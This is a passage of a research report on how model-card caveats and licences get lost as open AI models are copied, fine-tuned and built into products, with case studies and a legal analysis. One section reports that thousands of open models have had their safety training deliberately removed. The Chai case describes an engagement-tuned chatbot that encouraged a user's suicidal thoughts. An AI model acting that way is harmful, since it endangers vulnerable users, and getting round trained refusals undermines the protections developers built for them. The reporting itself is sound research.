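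Unsloth AI, however, restored the Llama 3.1 label in its *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, and NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* lists Meta's licence beside the MIT one. A builder who wants this model may find Meta's licence, a sentence pointing to it, or nothing, depending on which copy they find first. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists applications, including a coding assistant, that use DeepSeek's own MIT-labelled version.

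### From one model to the next

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, measured how often this happens between models. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the base-model field to link each derivative to its parent, forming family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations, and some trees span nearly 40 generations.

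The researchers then compared licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that they differed in 14.98% of pairs. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence came first, followed by two of Meta's Llama licences and two from the RAIL family, while Apache 2.0 and most of the Creative Commons licences came in the second half. The Gemma licence, which restricts uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

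The overall 85% rate combines model families that began with restrictions and families that began without them, so it doesn't measure how often restrictions survive. Permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up more than 60% of the licences that uploaders report, and a model that descends from an Apache model has no banned uses to lose. The label also allows only one licence for each model in this dataset, so someone who merges a Llama model with an Apache model can't show both.

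Licence counts, including those in the previous section, also rely on labels that can be misleading. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, scanned the licences of about 2.9 million models and warned that some carry an Apache label although their developers trained them using Llama.

Laufer and colleagues found that a model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. The cards of about 30% of derivative models contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not on those of merges or compressed copies, which suggests that they come from fine-tuning software.

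The researchers didn't count warnings, and a shorter card may have lost its benchmark tables but kept its limitations section. The trees also leave out every model whose uploader didn't specify a parent. Those uploaders probably passed on even less documentation.

However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models two or more derivations away from the original account for only 7% of downloads, so whether caveats survive the first copy matters far more than whether they survive later ones. There are also more caveats to lose at that first step than there used to be, since the same study found that licences with acceptable use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from licences without them.

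### From model to application

More caveats are lost when a model goes into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They searched Python code on GitHub, the main public site for software projects, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only projects whose code ran a model rather than only mentioned it in a comment, which left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. They then compared the licences in each project's files with those of the models it used.

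One study compared the licences of AI models with the licences found in projects that use them. The researchers could classify both licences in 362,424 pairings. In 128,568 of these (35.5%), the move from model to application broke the model's licence, nearly always because permissive terms had replaced restrictive ones.

The figure therefore includes a model at least once for each project that uses it and excludes models that no project uses, so it is not a share of all models. The calculation included fewer than one in 200 of the models the researchers collected.

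The result also depends heavily on how one reads AI licences. Pairings of a behavioural-use or similar AI licence with a permissive one made up 84.9% of the conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues counted these as conflicts because such AI licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. The conflict rate fell to 3.2% when they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which wasn't designed for AI licences, and to 1.1% with the table from an earlier study of AI models.

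Not all of this is clearly relicensing, because an MIT licence on a software project usually covers the project's own code. If the program only downloads Llama when somebody runs it, its author may not have meant to say anything about Llama's terms. This matters more for whether the project breached the model's licence than for whether the caveat reaches anyone. Only 0.4% of projects kept the AI licence of a model they used, so a person who builds on the other projects will find no banned uses in their licence files.

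The same team's follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, also found a low survival rate, the 4.2% mentioned earlier, in a different sample that covers only models with declared training data. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an AI licence with use restrictions, and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped it.

Behavioural-use licences are long and unfamiliar, which might explain why developers don't pass them on. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require much less, mainly that people who redistribute the work include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether developers meet even these conditions.

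Researchers traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and looked for licence texts and copyright notices in the files. In the 28,724 chains where the dataset, model and application all had permissive licence labels, only 4.2% of the 4,077 models included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, 74.2% included both. Large organisations did no better than others. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven included both.

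The researchers then followed the few models that had complete paperwork. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 5.75% of the 2,104 links from these models to applications. The search could miss a reworded notice, and an application that doesn't redistribute the model may not need one. Search errors can't account for the gap of more than 95% in licence texts, because the method found at least some of the licences in 93.6% of cases in a test on 1,089 repositories. The sample is also unusual because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the developers who do are more careful than the rest.

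The missing license text matters because the MIT and Apache texts contain a disclaimer meant to protect the developer from liability to builders. When a developer publishes only the license's name, builders have to look up that disclaimer themselves.

### Copies without safety training

A trained refusal has an advantage over a written caveat because it is part of the weights and is copied with them. A model that declines medical questions will normally still decline them after someone copies it under a new name. But people also deliberately remove this training and publish the resulting models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) refers to numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

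10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. With compressed copies, merges and related datasets, the total came to 12,360 repositories. A language model did the sorting and no person checked its accuracy, so these figures are rough. 10a Labs also cites an earlier count by the researcher Sokhansanj, which covered 8,608 models. Because thousands of these copies exist, a builder can end up with a model that has lost both its written caveats and its refusals, even if the builder removed neither.

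### Why caveats disappear

Jewitt and colleagues attribute the drift towards permissive licences to convenience, limited awareness of licensing, platform defaults and an open-source culture that values easy collaboration. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. None of these researchers asked the uploaders about their motives, which therefore have to be inferred from what the uploaders did.

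Some missing or wrong labels are plainly oversights. When robinsmits, in *Add License Tag*, asked Unsloth to add a missing licence label, the reply was "Whoops!!" and the label was added. In *Correct license tag to MIT to match TRELLIS upstream*, zeekay proposed changing an Apache label to MIT because the card's text gave MIT as the original licence. But DeepSeek mentioned the Llama licence in the documentation of a model it labelled MIT, so ignorance of the model's origin can't explain that label.

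Convenience is harder to test as an explanation. *Don't Trust the Label* suggests that developers fall back on a permissive label when they meet terms they can't satisfy. The team's 2025 study counts against this as the main explanation, because its software found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most developers could in principle have complied. They may still have found it too much trouble to read the terms and pass them on, or may not have wanted to restrict their own users, but comparing licences can't reveal either motive.

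The evidence for platform and software defaults is more direct. The card for deveg's *day1-train-model* is called "Unsloth Model Card" in the repository's history. It has a few lines on the model's origin, an Apache label, and nothing on uses or limits. The label suits that model, which derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. But ashishkgpian published a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same card layout and Apache label. The label probably came with the template and nobody changed it. The same default may explain the Apache label on the fine-tuned MedGemma, which also started from an Unsloth copy. Unsloth thus appears to have restored Meta's licence on its own upload, while its software contributed to the loss of that licence on models published by others.

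Hugging Face has sometimes prevented developers from using the correct licence label. In the forum thread *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, a user reported that the platform had rejected an upload labelled "llama3.1" and offered a list of accepted licences that began with Apache and MIT. The platform now displays Llama 3.1 labels, but at the time, a developer who didn't want to wait had a reason to choose a different one.

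The contrast between platforms also fits this explanation. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, and 91.9% of the applications in the 2026 audit included the full licence text. On Hugging Face, where people usually state the licence in the model card, hardly any models did. The two sites have different users, though, whose habits may explain part of the gap. The GitHub convention also seems to cover only a developer's own code, since the applications rarely kept the notices of the models they used.

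The belief that nobody enforces these licences is the hardest explanation to isolate. Copyleft licences, which require derivative works to stay under the same terms, are a useful comparison because their owners have sued and won damages. Developers do seem to pay attention to some restrictions. In the 2025 study, 25.3% of applications kept a model's copyleft licence, although copyleft made up only 6.3% of the projects' licences. AI licences showed almost no such effect, with 0.4% kept against a background rate of 0.2%.

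Fear of a lawsuit could explain this, but so could familiarity, because programmers have worked with copyleft for decades and have software that checks for it. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't always preserve copyleft. *Don't Trust the Label* found that copyleft survived only 0.9% of steps from a dataset to a model, compared with 39.0% from a model to an application. Developers may doubt that a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

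The available data can show that defaults cause some of the loss of caveats, but not whether a developer never read the licence or read it and expected no consequences. Hugging Face could learn more by automatically copying the parent's licence label and out-of-scope uses into each new card. The number of uploaders who left them in place would show how much of the loss came from defaults, and anyone who deleted them could no longer claim not to have known about them.

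## Cases of models used against their caveats

A lost or ignored caveat matters most when somebody builds the product it was meant to prevent. Journalists and researchers have documented a few such cases in enough detail to trace the caveat from the model card to the product and its consequences. The best documented case involves OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, which a software company adapted to write up doctors' appointments.

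### What OpenAI advised about Whisper

In its model card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, OpenAI recommends "against use in high-risk domains" such as decision-making. It says that transcripts may include text nobody spoke, which it calls hallucination, and strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

This caveat is better than most because it describes a particular failure and includes an instruction to check for it, but it doesn't mention medicine. A tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients does not choose a treatment, so its maker can argue that it isn't used for making decisions, even though the next doctor to read the note will rely on it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes Whisper as potentially quite useful to developers and concedes that nobody can restrict a released model to its "intended" uses.

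Whisper's caveat is stricter for builders who use OpenAI's hosted version than for those who download the weights. The licence label on OpenAI's *Whisper* page is Apache 2.0, so OpenAI advises people who download the weights against high-risk uses but doesn't ban those uses. It does ban customers of the hosted version from using it for certain high-stakes decision-making, according to its statement to Fox in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. Hint Health, a clinical software vendor, added the hosted version to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. OpenAI could close Hint Health's account if it decided that this use broke its rules.

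A third version of the caveat appears in Microsoft's cloud catalogue, where the entry for *openai-whisper-large* recommends that the model "be used with caution in high-risk domains". OpenAI itself advises against using the model in those domains, so a builder who reads only Microsoft's entry is told to be careful but not that OpenAI recommends against the use.

### How often Whisper invents text

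In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings, each about ten seconds long and containing roughly one sentence, through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. The recordings came from archived interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed the clips in April and May 2023 and compared the results. The text Whisper invents tends to differ between runs, so they looked for passages that changed and made the transcript longer than the speech, then checked these by hand.

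Researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of those tested. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something they judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. In one, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The true rate was probably higher, because the method compared two transcriptions of each clip and missed any invention that was the same in both.

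Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. When the researchers analysed these factors together, clips with more silence were more likely to contain invented text, while the diagnosis had no statistically significant effect. They expect similar problems for very elderly people and others who pause often, and doctors see many such patients.

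The Associated Press collected much higher figures from Whisper users in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). It interviewed a researcher who had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer who had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

These figures are compatible with 1.4%, because a full transcript covers far more than ten seconds. If every ten-second clip had a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the others, a 15-minute recording would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one. The independence assumption is crude, and the users' figures are anecdotes. But a low error rate per sentence can evidently still affect most appointments. (The AP report isn't fully independent of the study, since Hilke Schellmann worked on both.)

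The researchers also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they had selected the clips for Whisper's failures, and another service might fail on different ones. The result does show that software could transcribe these recordings without inventing sentences.

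When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text, an improvement they attributed to OpenAI's updates in late November. This is evidence that OpenAI could do more to prevent harm than give advice in the model card. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the AP that the problem seemed solvable if the company made it a priority. Improvements to a hosted service reach every customer, but a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it.

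### What Nabla did with it

The company Nabla sells software that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using it, and that it had transcribed an estimated seven million visits.

Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) explains why the company chose Whisper after comparing several transcription systems. Microsoft's Azure service recognised medical terms better, but Nabla wanted a model it could adapt. It fine-tuned Whisper on roughly 1,300 hours of French and English audio, which reduced the error rate on English medical terms from 26.7% to 19.6%.

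Nabla tested the model on medical language before relying on it, as OpenAI's model card recommends. But it used short read or dictated sentences, which contain few of the long pauses that seem to trigger hallucinations, so the test could have missed a failure that the same card describes. Nabla's account mentions neither hallucination nor OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses.

Two days after the AP report, Nabla (2024) replied that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were why it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical audio. If so, Nabla is a rare case of a builder changing its product because of a known limitation. But OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, so the three years of work can't all have been a response to its flaws. In 2023, Nabla had also given medical vocabulary as its reason for fine-tuning. The company may have started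 with vocabulary and turned to hallucinations later. It doesn't say whether the model card, its own testing or outside research led it to address them.

Nabla also described checking notes after transcription. Its software splits each draft note into individual facts and uses a language model to look for evidence of each one in the transcript and the patient's background information. This could catch errors made in writing the note, but it could miss a sentence that the speech model invented, because that sentence would already be in the transcript. The main safeguard is then the doctor, whom Nabla reminds to review each note. Doctors do this soon after the visit, while they still remember it.

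Doctors usually can't go back to the recording, because Nabla erases it by default. Saunders objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla answered that storing every appointment would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that doctors could keep a recording if their employer and the patient agreed. This is a reasonable defence of the policy. But the policy weakens Nabla's claim that nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue in nine million appointments, because doctors can't report invented sentences they don't notice.

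In a second post two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that three rounds of human review had found no hallucinations in its model's output on the 187 clips from the study. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour on those clips, but it doesn't show how often the model makes errors in appointments. OpenAI's updated version had also already eliminated the hallucinations on all but 12 of the clips.

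### Who answered for it

OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to reduce hallucinations. In its statement to Fox, it also correctly pointed out that its usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses and that its model card recommends against use in high-risk domains. Nothing else in the reply concerned medical use, and OpenAI left the builder to explain why the product existed.

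Nobody has publicly identified a patient injured by an invented sentence in a Nabla note. Such injuries could have gone unreported, because medical appointments are confidential and an invention is hard to tell from a doctor's mistake without a recording. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, said there was no legal or ethical clarity on whether the model's maker, the hospital or the clinician who missed an error should answer for it.

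Legal action over medical AI tools has so far concerned matters other than use against a model's caveats. Fox notes that in September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which the state had accused of overpromising the accuracy of the software it built for summarising patient records. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a class action that patients filed in April 2026 against health providers that used an AI tool to record appointments. The patients allege that the providers recorded them illegally, not that the notes were wrong. In both cases the target was a company closer to the patient than the developer of the underlying model was.

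Nabla (2026) announced in February that the American health system M Health Fairview would deploy Nabla's assistant throughout the organisation.

### Medical scribes since 2024

Better evidence of how these products perform in practice has appeared since the AP report. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, published in 2025, reports a randomised trial in which researchers assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's rival product DAX Copilot or their usual way of working for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. They rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.8 on a five-point scale, and doctors with DAX rated it at 2.7, both close to "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild adverse event.

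According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the inaccuracies were most often omissions or wrong pronouns. The trial therefore gives no sign that Nabla's origins in Whisper made it noticeably worse than its competitor. But the doctors reported only the errors they noticed, and they may spot an omission more easily than a plausible invented detail.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's procurement agency had approved 20 suppliers of AI medical scribes. The agency had given every supplier the same two simulated appointments, so their notes could be checked against known conversations. Nine of the 20 systems produced notes with fabricated information, such as a statement that no masses had been found, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one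 the doctor had prescribed.

The agency approved all the systems. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. A supplier could score zero on accuracy and still qualify. Doctors received guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the systems didn't have to make them confirm they had. The auditor general recommended adding this step, and the agency agreed to look into whether it was feasible.

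The auditors did not link the errors to particular suppliers or underlying models, so the audit does not establish whether any of the 20 systems went against an upstream caveat. It does show that a public buyer with direct evidence of invented text may leave the final check to doctors, much as OpenAI, in its card, leaves the builder to assess a use.

OpenAI is now moving customers of its hosted service to newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* reported OpenAI's claim that a version released in December 2025 produces 89% fewer hallucinations than hosted Whisper. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains how developers can switch, and its *Speech to text* lists 26 February 2027 as hosted Whisper's shutdown date.

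Whisper's open weights will remain available, and the large-v3-turbo version alone had 7.8 million downloads in one month of 2026. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the related large-v3 model invented text for 86.9% of test recordings that contained no speech, and reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that the flaw can also spread to other models, because developers train new systems on Whisper's transcripts. Someone who builds on one of those systems could inherit the flaw without ever having seen Whisper's model card.

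### GPT-J and the Chai chatbot

In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties in Belgium had taken his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot character on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without them. The newspaper had seen the messages, in which the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, but no court has established that the conversations caused his death.

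Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. In the model card, EleutherAI warns that GPT-J is not a product in itself and "cannot be used for human-facing interactions". It also states that the model is not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision "and/or" moderation. Because of the "and/or", a builder such as Chai could say that it had met the condition by fine-tuning alone, even though the warning was plainly about harmful output.

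The company had fine-tuned the model for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023), which the company published in the same month as the news reports, describes training a system to pick the replies that keep people talking. With GPT-J, this raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. A caveat that calls for fine-tuning without specifying its purpose doesn't rule out fine-tuning for engagement.

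Chai accepted moral blame instead of blaming the upstream developer, EleutherAI. Thomas Rianlan, one of Chai's founders, told the news site Vice that it would be wrong to hold EleutherAI's model responsible, because Chai had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging. The company added a message offering help to users who talked about suicide, but Vice's reporters still got harmful answers from the app afterwards. No fine or compensation is publicly known.

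### Stable Diffusion and sexual images

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion with academic and commercial partners in August 2022. The developers stated in the model card that the model was intended for research only, and they listed several kinds of misuse, including impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to people who hadn't agreed to see it. They also disclosed that the training data contained adult material and were not fit for use in a product without additional safety measures.

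The card said "research only", but the licence allowed commercial use as long as users followed its list of restrictions. Many start-ups relied on the licence, including the maker of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into portraits and became very popular in late 2022. When a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* tried it, 16 of her 100 portraits were topless, though she had not asked for this.

Other users set out to make illegal images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity said offenders mainly discussed Stable Diffusion. A caveat in a model card won't stop people who are willing to commit a serious crime.

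Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, told The Verge in 2022 that it was up to people whether they used the technology ethically and legally. The authorities have largely acted on the same view. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Three months later, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that create fake nude pictures of real people. No developer of an image model was a defendant in either case.

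Yet the developers, not the users, had chosen to train the model on a collection of web images and to release it with a filter for sexual images that anyone running it could switch off. The Stanford Internet Observatory later found more than 1,000 confirmed pictures of child abuse in that collection. Stability AI removed much of the adult material from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. This showed the company could do more than warn people, but the first version was already on thousands of computers and stayed in use.

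### Llama and China's military

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibits military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Some of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The six researchers had described the tool in a June 2024 paper, without saying whether anyone had put it into service. Nobody has documented any harm from it.

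Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, which put the responsibility on the researchers. It also dismissed the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was investing in AI. The prohibition was clear, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against people who already had the weights and worked for a foreign army.

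Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence and national security agencies, and the companies working for them, use Llama. It made similar exceptions for close allies. The general ban stayed in the policy, but whether it applies now depends on who the user is as well as what they do. The report may not have prompted the change, since an announcement involving more than a dozen partner companies presumably took longer than three days to prepare.

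### VibeVoice withdrawn

In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that can generate long conversations in realistic voices, for research. Its documentation prohibited using it to impersonate anyone without their recorded consent. Within weeks, Microsoft disabled the code's public page, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what they had done or whether anyone had been hurt.

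Microsoft treated the misuse of VibeVoice as its own responsibility, even though it had a written caveat. But it had released VibeVoice under the permissive MIT licence, and other people had already copied the code and continued to share it, which limited what Microsoft could do. Google faced the same limit that November, when it removed its Gemma models from its AI Studio website over defamation claims but left the weights available to download.

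### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the use go against the caveat? | Documented harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Nabla | Arguably | Invented text in tests of Whisper; no identified patient | OpenAI improved the hosted model; Nabla retrained its own and added checks |
| GPT-J and Chai | Arguably | One death, with the cause disputed | Chai added a help message |
| Stable Diffusion | Yes, for abusive images | Thousands of illegal images | The developer filtered later training data; prosecutors charged a user |
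| Llama and ChatBIT | Yes | None known | Meta allowed some military uses |
| VibeVoice | Yes, according to Microsoft | Not disclosed | Microsoft withdrew the code |

The two commercial builders, Nabla and Chai, used models whose caveats were imprecise enough for them to argue that they had complied. The clearest violations came from people who had little to fear from the developer, such as anonymous offenders and researchers tied to a foreign military. This suggests that more precise caveats would mainly deter companies with customers and a reputation to protect, and would do little to stop people who already know that the developer disapproves.

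Among these cases, only Nabla says that a model's known limits changed how it built its product. Its account is hard to check, but it is the best evidence here that a warning can be useful. Nabla stayed in medicine and built safeguards. If its improvements work as described, patients may be better off than if Nabla had picked a model whose developer disclosed nothing.

For OpenAI and Meta, the caveat served mainly as a public defence. OpenAI could also say that it was improving the model, while Meta could only point to its policy and argue that the model was out of date. The defence somewhat reduced their moral blame, because each company had said in advance that it didn't want its model used this way, but it did nothing to help anyone the use might harm.

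The Whisper case comes closest to leaving nobody responsible. A patient with a false entry in their record would find that OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses, that Nabla had told the doctor to review the note, and that the doctor had approved it without a recording to check it against. Each did something sensible and can point to someone else who should have caught the error. In practice, the doctor seems most likely to be held responsible as the last person to approve the note, even though the doctor didn't choose the speech model and, in many hospitals, didn't choose the product either.

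### Why these cases can't give a rate of compliance

All five cases became public because something went wrong or looked alarming. If a hospital supplier reads OpenAI's advice and chooses another model, no journalist writes about it. Suppose 1,000 firms consider using a model for something its card advises against. One case may reach the news whether ten of them go ahead or all 1,000 do, because reporters have limited time and most harm is hard to trace. The number of published cases is therefore compatible with almost any rate of compliance.

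The selection also favours builders whose base model is publicly known. The public can connect Nabla to Whisper because Nabla wrote openly about its choice of model, and Chai to GPT-J partly because its staff published research. A company that keeps its base model secret can ignore the same caveat with much less risk of appearing in a study like this. Dramatic incidents, such as a death or a military project, also get more attention than a wrong dose in a patient's file.

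Reported cases can show that a caveat failed to stop a particular use, and sometimes why, but not how often caveats fail. Obeyed caveats go unreported, which makes compliance look worse than it is, while undiscovered violations make it look better. More incident reports would not solve this, since they would leave out the same kinds of cases.

Calculating a rate would require a sample of products that researchers chose before knowing whether anything had gone wrong. Ontario's procurement came close, because all of its suppliers had to take the same test regardless of their record. If the agency had also asked each supplier which model it used and what that model's developer advised about medical use, it could have counted how many had gone against a caveat and checked whether their notes were worse.

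## Whether licences and platform terms make caveats binding

After Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had built on Llama, Meta responded that its policy forbade military use. A rule in a policy binds someone who agreed to it, because it then forms part of a contract. Publishing the rule isn't enough to bind people who never agreed, but it can still bind them if the company owns something that nobody may copy without permission and gives that permission on conditions. To enforce a caveat against a builder, a developer therefore has to show either that the builder agreed to it or that model weights can be legally owned.

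### Agreeing to terms

American courts usually enforce "clickwrap" agreements, which require the user to click "I agree" before continuing. "Browsewrap" terms are available through a link that the user doesn't have to open, and to enforce them, the company must show that the user knew about them or had reasonable notice.

In 2002, a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded Netscape's free program SmartDownload had not agreed to its licence. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp*, they could get the program by clicking a button, and the page mentioned a licence only further down. Users of Communicator, another free Netscape program, had to view and accept a licence first. In a passage quoted by Internet Library, the court ruled that mentioning terms on "a submerged screen" is not enough when a company urges consumers to download free software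 at the click of a button.

A more visible link doesn't necessarily make terms binding. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble, Inc* (2014), another appeals court considered a bookseller's website that had a conspicuous link to its terms on every page. The court held that even a link close to the buttons customers must click was not enough if the site did nothing else to draw attention to the terms or get customers to accept them.

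Both cases concerned consumers. A commentary on JD Supra argues that *Nguyen* probably doesn't carry over to dealings between businesses, and a software company would struggle to persuade a judge that it didn't know models come with terms. Actual knowledge of the terms also counts. *What's a Browsewrap?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, mentions earlier cases in which courts held companies to a website's terms because they kept using the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A developer could send such a letter to a firm that is misusing its model, but a firm running its own copy of the weights takes nothing further from the developer, unlike those companies, which kept using someone else's website.

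People must accept Google's terms before downloading MedGemma, which makes those terms a clickwrap agreement. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that the official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion also require a click. They also found that Stability AI itself operated a Hugging Face page where people could use Stable Diffusion 3.5 without seeing a link to any terms.

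A caveat in a model card is less likely to be binding. The symptom-checker firm read the words "research only, not for medical use", so it can't claim ignorance. But the developer offered those words as information about the model and never asked anyone to accept them, so reading them didn't amount to a promise to avoid medical use.

### Attaching conditions to a property right

Free-software licences have long worked without users clicking to accept them, and *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows why. Robert Jacobsen gave away his model-railway software under a licence that required anyone distributing a modified version to credit the original authors and describe the changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated this as, at most, a breach of contract. The appeals court held that the terms were conditions on the permission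 to copy, so someone who ignored them had no permission and could be infringing copyright. An infringement claim doesn't require proof that the user agreed to the terms, and it makes a court order to stop the copying easier to get.

Even where copyright exists, not every caveat can be such a condition. As Henderson and Lemley explain, an infringement claim requires the broken term to be linked to the copyright owner's rights, chiefly the right to control copying. Other promises in a licence, called covenants, are enforceable only as contract terms. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of the online game World of Warcraft used a program that played for them. This broke a rule of the game, but an appeals court held that it didn't infringe copyright, because the rule concerned how people played.

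A ban on medical use closely resembles that rule. The symptom-checker firm makes the same copy of the weights whether its users are patients or programmers. A developer could improve its chances by expressly making permission to copy and distribute depend on how the model is used, as behavioural-use licences try to do. A court might still question whether medical advice has anything to do with copying.

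### Whether anyone owns the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American copyright law protects a model's weights at all. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human had creative control over it, and has compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, in which developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

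One argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no person can easily read, and that someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, not just an idea in it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. Their answer is convincing for the individual numbers but less so for the model as a whole, since a developer who spends months selecting data and correcting a model's behaviour shapes the result. They accept that developers have some control but think it is no more direct than the control a person has by writing a prompt. Chae and colleagues, who also doubt that copyright covers weights, report that there was still no settled precedent in 2026.

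Developers have only weak alternatives to claiming copyright in the weights. They rarely own the text they train on, and taking everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. A developer that argued its model is a compressed copy of the training data would concede a point that authors and newspapers are trying to prove against AI companies in court. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but a builder can run the same weights with other software.

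Apart from copyright, the EU has a database right, which rewards investment instead of creativity and might protect model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that a file of weights might qualify as a collection of independent numbers. The main obstacle is a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that only investment in collecting existing material counts, not investment in creating it. Training seems to create the numbers, though one could say it reorganises information already in the data. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also considers the right arguably available, including for fine-tuned weights.

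If this argument succeeded, a developer could take legal action against people who reused a substantial part of its weights without permission, even if they had never agreed to a licence. But the right belongs only to companies and individuals based in the EU. The French company Mistral could perhaps claim it, but Meta and Alibaba, whose models are among the most widely copied, could not claim it on their own behalf.

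### What a contract can do by itself

A developer without a property right has to rely on contract, and in the United States even a valid contract may be unenforceable. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left some material unprotected so that everyone could use it.

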